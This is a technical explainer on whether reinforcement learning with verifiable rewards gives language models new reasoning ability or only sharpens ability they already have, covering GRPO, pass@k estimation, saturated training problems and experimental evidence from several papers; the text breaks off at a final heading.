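# Reinforcement learning and reasoning in language models: new ability, sharper use of old ability, and why gains stop

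## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason, and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check, such as competition mathematics and programming exercises. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. Nobody has to write out worked solutions for the model to copy. Developers now routinely use RLVR to turn a general language model into a strong mathematical reasoner, and scores rise, often substantially.

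Researchers disagree about what the training adds. Some hold that it gives a model reasoning ability it lacked, while others hold that the model could already produce the right solutions, but only rarely, and that training makes them more frequent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) still treat the question as open in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. It is also unclear why improvement tends to stall once a model gets most of its training questions right, even when it still fails many harder questions elsewhere.

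### What the training starts from

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. To produce a response, software draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this randomness, the same model may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a "policy", meaning a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt.

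The "base model" is the model before the reinforcement learning under study, and it has often had other training after pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used purely pretrained models for mathematics, but for code it mostly used instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained to follow requests. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) started from a small model already trained on the output of a much stronger one. Reinforcement learning may well add different things to a purely pretrained model and to one trained on thousands of long worked solutions, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of model it started from.

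### One training step

The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows the procedure at full scale. It lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions. For each question the model wrote 16 rollouts. A rollout is one complete response, made up of a chain of thought (the reasoning text before the answer) and the answer. Simple rules scored all 512 rollouts in a step. In mathematics the final answer had to match the known one, and in programming the code had to pass a set of test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that put their reasoning between designated tags. The rules did not score the content of the reasoning, so a bad argument for a correct answer did not lower the reward.

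The quantity that this procedure tries to raise is simple. Write p(x) for the chance that a single attempt at problem x succeeds, which is the total probability the policy gives to all responses ending in the right answer. The objective is the average of p(x) over the training problems:

J = E[ p(x) ]

J is an average success rate on single attempts. It contains no reward for solving a problem in several different ways, or for keeping a small chance of success on a hard one. Many implementations also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts too far from a reference copy of itself. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, uses this penalty.

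Nobody can list every response a model might give, so the training software estimates the direction of improvement from samples. The gradient of a response's probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. It follows that the gradient of p(x) is an average, over the model's own responses, of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward leaves this average unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the resulting rule, which in simplified notation reads

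∇J = E[ A · ∇ log π(response | problem) ]

where π is the policy and A is the advantage, meaning how much better or worse a rollout scored than expected. A positive advantage pushes the probability of that rollout up and a negative one pushes it down.

Algorithms differ in where the expectation comes from. An older one, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network and compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same problem:

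A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, r_i is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the update pushes the model strongly toward each of the four correct responses and mildly away from each of the twelve wrong ones. If 12 of 16 are correct, the advantages are +0.58 for correct rollouts and −1.73 for wrong ones. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem at that step.

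In this basic form of GRPO, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake and then corrects it to reach the right answer, training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at once and then made 16 updates from them, so by the later updates the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token's term by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips that ratio to keep the policy from moving too far on one batch.

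Most of the dispute arises because, in this procedure, the model learns only from responses it happens to write. If 2% of attempts at a problem succeed, a group of 16 contains at least one success about 28% of the time. If 0.1% succeed, that falls to 1.6%. A solution that the base model would write once in a billion tries will almost certainly never appear, so no reward can reinforce it directly. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether training can still reach such solutions in stages, by first making their components common.

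### Learning by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains the model to imitate, token by token, example responses supplied by the developers. *DeepSeekMath* puts SFT and reinforcement learning into one formula, in which both adjust the log-probabilities of a set of responses. In SFT, the responses come from a prepared dataset and every token has a weight of 1. In GRPO, the model generates the responses itself, and the weight depends on the reward and may be negative.

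Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger model. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models this way. The stronger model's outputs can contain methods that the student would almost never have written unaided, which is why Yue and colleagues use distillation as their main contrast with RLVR. If a distilled model solves problems that were out of reach before, those outputs explain where the ability came from.

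### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt is correct. Users mostly care about this measure, but it barely distinguishes a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it about once in fifty attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, and it shows this difference clearly when k is large. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to assess Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

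For a problem with success probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. At large k, researchers read this average as the model's coverage: the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts.

In practice p is unknown. The tempting shortcut is to draw n responses, count the c correct ones and put c/n into the formula in place of p. That gives a biased answer, too low on average, because (1−p)^k is a convex function of p and chance errors in the estimate therefore do not cancel out. Chen, Tworek and their co-authors instead draw at least k responses and compute

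pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized subsets of the responses that contain no correct one. With ten responses, one of them correct, and k = 5, exactly half of the subsets include the correct response, and the estimate is 0.5. The shortcut would have given 0.41.

### Two problems

A made-up example shows how pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves problem A with probability 0.5 and problem B with probability 0.02. After RLVR the values are 0.95 and 0.001. The averages over the two problems are then:

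| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.61 |

With one attempt, the trained model scores nearly twice as high as the base model. The two are level by four attempts, and at 256 the base model solves almost everything while the trained model usually misses B. The entire gain in pass@1 came from A, which the base model could already solve, and more attempts on A soon stop helping either model.

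Sampling is one plausible reason why B gets worse even though the objective counts it equally. At the start, nearly every group of 16 rollouts on A contains both right and wrong answers and so produces an update, while only about 28% of groups on B do. Both sets of updates change the same weights, so habits that help on A may displace the unusual line of reasoning that B needs. Once the success rate on B has fallen to one in a thousand, the model rarely produces a correct rollout that could raise it again.

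Researchers also track this narrowing token by token, through entropy. At any point in a response the entropy of the policy is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

summed over every token v that could come next. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If one of them has probability 0.99, H is 0.06. During RLVR the average often drops steeply, a pattern known as entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces it mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which makes sense, since those are the tokens whose probability the updates raise. Low entropy means that the model nearly always makes the same choice, and that choice may be right or wrong. It is a warning sign for coverage, but it does not measure coverage.

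### How the question arose

The first hint that reinforcement learning might sharpen old ability rather than add new ability came in February 2024. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 mathematics questions and 64 rollouts per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Over many attempts, the training improved majority-vote accuracy, which takes the most common answer as the model's answer, but did not improve pass@k. *DeepSeekMath* concluded that the training had apparently lifted correct responses already among the model's likely ones, and had not improved its "fundamental capabilities".

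The passage was a short part of a long paper and covered one model and two benchmarks. The rewards came from a learned scoring model rather than a direct check of the answer, so this was not quite RLVR. The researchers suspected that the result might be explained by their choice of questions, all of which had already been used in the model's instruction tuning.

DeepSeek-R1 made the question urgent in January 2025. This time DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT first. On the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Over the run, the model's responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one stage its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. DeepSeek had skipped SFT because it hypothesized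 that human examples might limit exploration and that unrestricted training would better bring out "novel reasoning capabilities". It presented the result as a model developing advanced strategies that no one had taught it.

A rise of 62 points is hard to dismiss as a minor refinement, but pass@1 alone does not show where it came from. Suppose the base model had solved every AIME problem with probability 0.156, which it surely did not. It would then have solved about 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts. A rise of that size is equally compatible with a base model that could already produce nearly all the answers given enough attempts and with one that could not produce most of them.

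### The two claims

The sharpening claim is that RLVR makes responses the base model could already produce more likely, without adding new ones. If this is right, the base model should solve every problem the trained model solves when it gets enough attempts. Yue and colleagues argued for this claim in 2025, after finding that base models overtook their trained versions as the number of attempts per problem grew. On the theoretical side, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) analyses methods in which a model trains on its own judgement of its responses, and proves that the success of these methods depends on how much probability the base model already puts on good responses.

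The new-ability claim is that RLVR can train a model to solve problems that the base model fails to solve even in a large, stated number of attempts. The claim needs a stated number because a language model gives every token some probability. A base model could therefore in principle write any text, and with unlimited attempts, no solution would count as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an extremely large number of attempts, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a solution. Their own comparisons mostly stop between 128 and 1,024 attempts.

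The example can be extended with a problem C that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts and the trained model solves once in three. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 0.3% chance of solving C, so by that standard the trained model has a new ability. With a million attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve C, and the same change would count as sharpening. The line between the two claims is therefore partly a matter of degree, though the difference can be enormous, and a solution that takes 100,000 attempts to find is of little use.

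A single training run can improve a model's reliability on some problems, lose its ability to solve others and add the ability to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both gains and losses, and warns that a falling average does not rule out new ability on particular problems. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes narrowing early in training and real expansion if training goes on long enough. Researchers still disagree. In June 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued that training can create new ability. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* argued that it sharpens existing ability, on the evidence that training had changed a model's final outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

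### Why gains stop

Researchers call a training problem saturated when the current model answers it correctly in nearly every rollout. As a model improves, more of its training problems become saturated, and progress slows or ends. For example, Kim and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already answered the 7,500 MATH training questions correctly in 82.6% of attempts. Standard RLVR on those questions raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.9%.

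When Kim and colleagues trained the model on 2,147 other questions, chosen because it got them right about half the time, its average rose to 44.0%. The mostly solved questions had therefore been limiting its improvement, probably because GRPO assigns zero advantages when every rollout is correct.

What a stall means depends on which claim is true. If RLVR only sharpens existing ability, a stall may mean that the base model has few rare correct answers left to reinforce, in which case fresh problems will help for a while and then stop helping. If RLVR can build new ability, a stall may only mean that training has run short of informative problems. The jump to 44.0% shows that this model was short of them. The jump doesn't settle which claim is true, because if the model already gets a question right half the time, it could solve that question before the training began.

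## The case that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing ability

Researchers who hold the sharpening view picture a model's possible responses to a problem as a branching tree. A few branches end in the right answer, and the model takes some branches far more often than others. These researchers think pretraining creates the branches and RLVR only changes how often the model takes each one. Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR has not yet led language models to discover new ways of reasoning, because a base model with enough attempts can already solve nearly everything its trained version can. They contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which started with no strategy and surpassed the best human players by playing against itself and learning from the results. Many people expected RLVR to let language models discover new ways of reasoning in the same way.

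### What happens as attempts increase

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared five base models with trained versions that other groups had released. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training questions and rewarded only for correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged in difficulty from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

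Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could generate up to 16,384 tokens. Sampling used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each position. Each model generated 128 responses per problem on most benchmarks, and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, an easier competition set.

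The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. But the base models' scores climbed faster as the number of attempts, k, grew, and they overtook the trained models somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME results. On AIME 2024, these models initially led their base models by up to nearly 30 points, but the base models eventually overtook them.

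Programming gives a cleaner test because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of test cases by luck. In one comparison, Yue and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M against a version trained on 12,000 programming problems, using 279 recent problems from LiveCodeBench and two older benchmarks. The curves crossed as they had in mathematics, and they also crossed for a vision-language model trained on geometry problems with diagrams.

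### Six algorithms and a longer run

All of those trained models used GRPO or something close to it, so the result might have been due to a weakness of one algorithm. To check, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms, using 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and 8 rollouts per problem. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score and in which rollouts they keep. For instance, RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others, while DAPO discards groups in which every rollout got the same reward and samples more to replace them. The table gives scores on 821 Omni-MATH problems held out of training and on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH.

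| Model | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

All six algorithms more than doubled pass@1, but none changed pass@256 by much. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as a ceiling and measure how far each trained model's pass@1 falls below it. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, the gap is between 41 and 45 points for every algorithm. If that ceiling is real, the trained models reliably solve well under half of the problems the base model can solve.

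The same table weakens Yue and colleagues' stronger claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones at large k. On MATH500 all six trained models finish slightly above the base model, and on Omni-MATH three of them do. The margins are tiny (0.6 points is about five problems out of 821), so coverage appears to have hardly changed, which fits sharpening very well but isn't narrowing.

The range of held-out problems the model could solve did narrow with longer training. Between 150 and 450 steps of GRPO, pass@256 on these problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, although pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 28.3%. On the training problems, pass@1 rose much more, from 26.1% to 42.5%. The extra training mostly improved the model on problems it had already seen.

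Yue and colleagues tried several remedies for the loss of coverage. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped a little at large k, but the base model still scored higher. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model barely changed pass@1 but, surprisingly, made pass@128 much worse. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so low entropy accounts for only part of the loss.

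### Whether the base model's successes are genuine

A model given 1,024 attempts at an AIME question can be right by accident, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on some GSM8K questions, choosing those that a model got right at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had 25 such questions and reached the answer by correct reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 and did so on 23.

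For AIME 2024, the researchers removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of 30. The base model rarely solved seven of these. Its reasoning on one was too sketchy to judge, and it had at least one valid solution for five of the other six. For the trained model, the count was four out of six. These numbers are small, and guessing matters most on AIME, but they show no sign that the base model relies on lucky guesses more than the trained model does. This check does not address more general objections to pass@k as a measure of ability.

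Results on individual problems matter more than averages here, because a trained model could solve some problems its base model cannot and still have a lower average. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its SimpleRL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a slice of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, both models solved 19, only the base model solved another four, and only the trained model solved one. Across the Minerva problems, training made success rates near 100% more common and low success rates rarer, but it also increased the number of problems never solved.

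None of this shows that the two models solve a problem in the same way. To test that, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) )

where x is the problem, y_t is the t-th token of the response and T is its length. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model had predicted every token with certainty. They picked two AIME problems at random, had the base and trained models write 16 responses to each, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own. They looked, in other words, like the base model's more typical work.

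Two random problems are weak evidence that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Problems that only the trained model solves are a harder test, and *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examines three of these from an Olympiad benchmark. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's reasoning was 1.52, compared with 1.32 for the trained model. Wu and colleagues call this gap modest and conclude that training amplified the base model's rare responses.

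But perplexity is an average per token, and small differences multiply over a long response. Over 1,000 tokens, the gap between 1.52 and 1.32 makes that exact response about 10^61 times less likely from the base model. Much of the difference may be wording that does not affect whether a solution works, but perplexity cannot separate wording from substance. It can also miss an improbable but decisive step, because a single token with probability 0.001 raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by less than 1%. The perplexity results are therefore compatible with sharpening but add little to the evidence from counting solved problems.

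### Distillation as a contrast

Yue and colleagues found that distillation can raise a base model's coverage, although RLVR did not. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its RLVR version, an instruction-tuned version, and a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k. A network of this size can therefore learn to solve more problems when given examples from outside its own repertoire, so its size alone does not explain why coverage failed to rise under RLVR.

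The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The distilled model learned from R1, a far larger model that had itself gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Someone who believes reinforcement learning creates new ability could argue that it created some of what R1 passed on. Defenders of sharpening would reply that this ability came from R1's pretraining, and the experiment can't show which is right.

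In a related comparison, Wu and colleagues tested SFT against DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to SFT's 36.0%) but much lower with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%). The same reversal occurred on MATH500. It did not occur on AIME 2024, where DAPO finished ahead, but by only one of 30 problems.

### The argument from solutions that never appear

Wu and colleagues also offer a reason to expect this pattern. RLVR is "on-policy", meaning it can reinforce only what the model itself samples. Earlier versions of *The Invisible Leash*, including the February 2026 version, present this argument as a theorem.

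Suppose the base model assigns probability zero to a correct response y*. Training starts from the base model, so the policy never samples y* at the first step. The gradient is an average over sampled responses, so y* contributes nothing to it and its probability stays at zero. The same holds at every later step. If every correct response to a problem starts at probability zero, a model trained with RLVR will never solve that problem, however many attempts it gets, and its coverage there will not rise above the base model's.

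No real language model satisfies the premise, because every token has a nonzero probability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a small threshold, ε. They consider a correct response within practical reach only if q(y*) > ε. They tie ε to the number of attempts, k. The chance that a response with probability p never appears in k attempts is (1−p)^k, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/k. If a solution does not appear in 8,192 attempts, its probability is therefore below about 0.00037, with 95% confidence.

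A behavior that earned no reward may still be learnable. Concluding that the model cannot learn it requires assumptions about the reward, the sampling and the network.

The sharpening argument depends on the reward being all or nothing. Under such a reward, an attempt that fails on its last line scores zero, just like one that fails on its first, so GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. If a program instead earned credit for each test case it passed, training could favour the attempts that came closest and gradually move the model toward a solution it had never written.

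Sampling has to be limited, and the size of the limit matters a great deal. Suppose a training run visits a problem 100 times with 16 rollouts each. A solution that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts has an 80% chance of appearing in those 1,600 rollouts, while one it writes once in 100,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance. Even a single appearance can have a large effect, because one success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what each success gets when four of the 16 succeed. Whether training reinforces a solution just beyond the sampling limit therefore depends on luck and the number of rollouts.

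The theorem depends most on the assumption that nothing transfers from one problem to another. It assumes that only attempts at a problem can change the probability of that problem's solution, y*, but a neural network uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose a solution has four steps, each of which the base model gets right 5% of the time. The whole solution has a probability of about 6 in a million and will practically never appear. If training on other, easier problems raises each step to 60%, the probability of the whole solution rises to 13%, and a group of 16 rollouts will contain it about nine times in ten, even though the model had never been rewarded on this problem.

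Wu and colleagues consider one indirect way that training could make y* more likely. When training pushes down wrong tokens, the probability it takes from them spreads to the others, including the tokens of y*. They prove that K such updates can raise the probability of a response of T tokens by a factor of at most exp(2ηTK), where η is the step size, and they argue that ε times any fixed factor is still negligible. That is true if ε shrinks toward zero while everything else stays fixed. But at a realistic ε of 0.00037, a thousandfold increase would make the solution common, and the bound allows far more than that: a factor of e^200 with η = 0.001, 1,000 tokens and 100 updates. The proof is therefore a good reason to expect RLVR to struggle with solutions the model never samples, but it doesn't show that RLVR must fail. Experiments with staged training on problems the base model never solves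 test whether it does.

The theory also has a consequence that sits awkwardly with the experiments. Suppose training could find the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Wu and colleagues show that this ideal policy is

π(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) · exp(β R(x, y))

where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Every correct response becomes more likely by the same factor relative to every wrong one. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, the ideal policy solves it with probability

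p′ = e^β p / (e^β p + 1 − p)

With e^β = 50, a success rate of 2% becomes about 50%, and a rate of 0.1% becomes about 5%. Perfect sharpening would not reduce coverage, because p′ is never lower than p and so pass@k cannot fall on any problem, for any k. When trained models can no longer solve problems that their base models could, the cause must be that real training departs from this ideal, through small samples, shared weights or (as Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue) overtraining.

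### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues measured how often this happens, allowing far more attempts per problem than Yue and colleagues had. For most models they allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and at least 1,024 in science, coding, logic, language and factual questions. Their main subject was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter NVIDIA model whose training was unusually long and included several measures to keep it exploring. Its base model had already been trained on R1's outputs. Four members of the team had also worked on ProRL, which its developers had presented as expanding what a model can reason about, so they had no obvious motive to contradict that claim.

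| Trained model | Both solve | Lost after RLVR | Gained after RLVR | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |

The budget for OLMo-2-1B was 256 attempts, on mathematics only. Every model lost more problems than it gained, and ProRL lost 3.6 for each one it gained. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%.

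The ratio exaggerates the imbalance between losses and gains, because the base models could already solve many more problems than they failed. ProRL's base model could solve 2,563 of these problems, and the trained model failed on 6.8% of them. The trained model also solved 5.7% of the 841 problems that the base model had failed. In mathematics alone, the loss rate was 4.4% and the gain rate was 6.6%. Some of the losses and gains are also due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may not solve it in a given batch of attempts.

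Even with this correction, the gains are small. After a long training run designed to encourage exploration, ProRL still failed on 94% of the problems that its base model had failed to solve. This is strong evidence that RLVR, as these groups practised it, mostly uses abilities the base model already has, but weaker evidence that RLVR reduces what a model can do.

Wu and colleagues also report exceptions on some puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a set of automatically generated tasks. ProRL reached solutions that its base model almost never found on several of these, including a graph-colouring task with 20 points and a one-dimensional version of the ARC pattern puzzles. On others, such as counting animals' legs or working out family relationships, ProRL covered less than its base model. Wu and colleagues cleaned up the answer formats before scoring, because base models often made formatting errors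 that an automatic checker would have marked wrong, such as writing a palindrome with spaces between its letters. Without this step, some of the trained model's tidier formatting would have looked like new ability.

They also distinguished token-level entropy, which falls in entropy collapse, from answer-level entropy, which measures how widely a model's final answers vary over 32 attempts. On five mathematics benchmarks, ProRL's average token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while its answer-level entropy halved, from 1.30 to 0.66. Some of that fall is improvement, since a model that is right more often will repeat the right answer more often. But it also shows that a model can vary more from token to token while settling on fewer different answers.

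### Counting distinct lines of reasoning

Pass@k measures only whether at least one attempt succeeded, so a model that can solve a problem in five ways gets the same score as a model that can solve it in only one, if both succeed. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, tried to count the different ways models answered each problem. They collected 256 responses per problem from four kinds of model: a base model, the same model after RLVR, the same model after SFT on R1's outputs, and the SFT model after further RLVR. They then grouped responses that shared enough short runs of characters, keeping correct and incorrect responses apart. The table gives the average number of groups per problem. The results for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are from models with 7 billion parameters, and the rest are from models with 1.5 billion.

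| Benchmark | Base | RLVR | SFT | SFT, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, correct | 4.4 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2024, incorrect | 88.2 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 22.6 |
| AIME 2025, correct | 4.4 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| AIME 2025, incorrect | 97.1 | 41.1 | 67.2 | 16.5 |
| AMC 2023, correct | 15.1 | 8.0 | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| AMC 2023, incorrect | 52.3 | 21.0 | 36.1 | 7.6 |
| HumanEval, correct | 23.6 | 5.8 | 48.9 | 26.6 |
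| HumanEval, incorrect | 54.4 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 |

RLVR cut the number of distinct wrong responses every time, partly because a more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses to sort into groups. The fall in distinct correct responses is stronger evidence that variety shrank. A more accurate model has more correct responses to sort, so the count should rise if variety stays the same. Instead, it fell in seven of the eight comparisons, including a drop from 23.6 to 5.8 on HumanEval. SFT raised the count every time. Matsutani and colleagues think this explains why developers get good results from SFT followed by RLVR, with SFT adding new correct routes and RLVR removing wrong ones.

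Comparing responses by their shared characters can miss cases where two responses make the same argument in different words, and R1's long, discursive style probably raises the SFT counts. Matsutani and colleagues therefore also compared responses by meaning. They sorted sentences from all four kinds of model into 2,000 clusters and tracked how often each model visited each cluster. After RLVR, a few clusters received a much larger share of the visits, and the drop in visits from the most visited clusters to the least was about 2.5 times as steep. SFT made the drop about a third as steep. Two quite different measures thus indicate that RLVR concentrates a model on fewer reasoning paths, as the sharpening account predicts.

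### What the holders of this view concede

Yue et al. and Wu et al. both limit their claim to current methods, and neither says that reinforcement learning can never teach a language model to reason in new ways. Yue et al. leave open whether a much larger training run would eventually overtake the base model.

Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR differs from AlphaGo Zero partly because a mathematics problem has vastly more possible responses than a Go position has moves. A language model that started from nothing would therefore almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by steering the model toward sensible text, but it also keeps the model close to familiar patterns, because most departures from them produce nonsense, earn no reward and become rarer still. Starting from a distilled model gives training better patterns to build on, but Yue and colleagues expect that benefit to be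 temporary.

They name longer and larger training, better exploration and multi-turn interaction as possible ways past this limit. In most RLVR the model answers once and the answer is graded. An agent that could run its program, read the error message and try again would get information that its pretraining did not supply, and it might learn from experiences it could not have produced alone. Wu and colleagues leave open whether RLVR can move beyond the model it starts from. They suggest deliberately giving more probability to solutions the model neglects, through explicit exploration or by combining RLVR with other kinds of training.

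## The case that reinforcement learning can build new ability

The experiments behind the sharpening view mostly used standard mathematics and programming benchmarks, where base models could already solve many problems within a few hundred attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that such tests were unlikely to reveal new ability. If a model can already reach the right answers, it can earn more reward by producing them more often, without learning anything new. A benchmark average can also hide a new skill if the problems require several skills and training improves only one.

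Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, accept that RLVR often only sharpens existing ability. They expect this when responses are short, the training problems are narrow and the reward is all or nothing. In their experiments, this kind of training on MATH problems rarely let a model solve problems it had failed in 256 attempts before training. When the training also rewarded useful intermediate steps, the model solved many of them.

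Several groups have looked for new ability directly by building tasks that the starting model almost always fails, and where they know which skills the model has already learned.

### An invented programming language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a collection of programming tasks. The most unusual ones are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape with a row of coloured marks. A factory can remove the front mark and route the robot according to that mark's colour, or add a mark at the back. Sun and colleagues wrote new puzzles and a new text language for describing factories, so no model could have seen either in pretraining.

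The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given run of colours, such as blue-red-red-red, anywhere along its length. There were 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. It solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was probably below about 0.023%, or less than one in 4,000.

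In one failed attempt, the base model correctly chose to write a finite-state machine, a program that keeps track of how much of the pattern it has matched so far. But its program rejected the robot at the first wrong colour, so it could accept only tapes that began with the pattern. It also left out keywords that the language requires. After training, the model's program returned to an earlier state after a mismatch and kept scanning. On this puzzle, at least, the base model could already identify the general approach, and training taught it to implement that approach.

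### From almost no successes to nearly all

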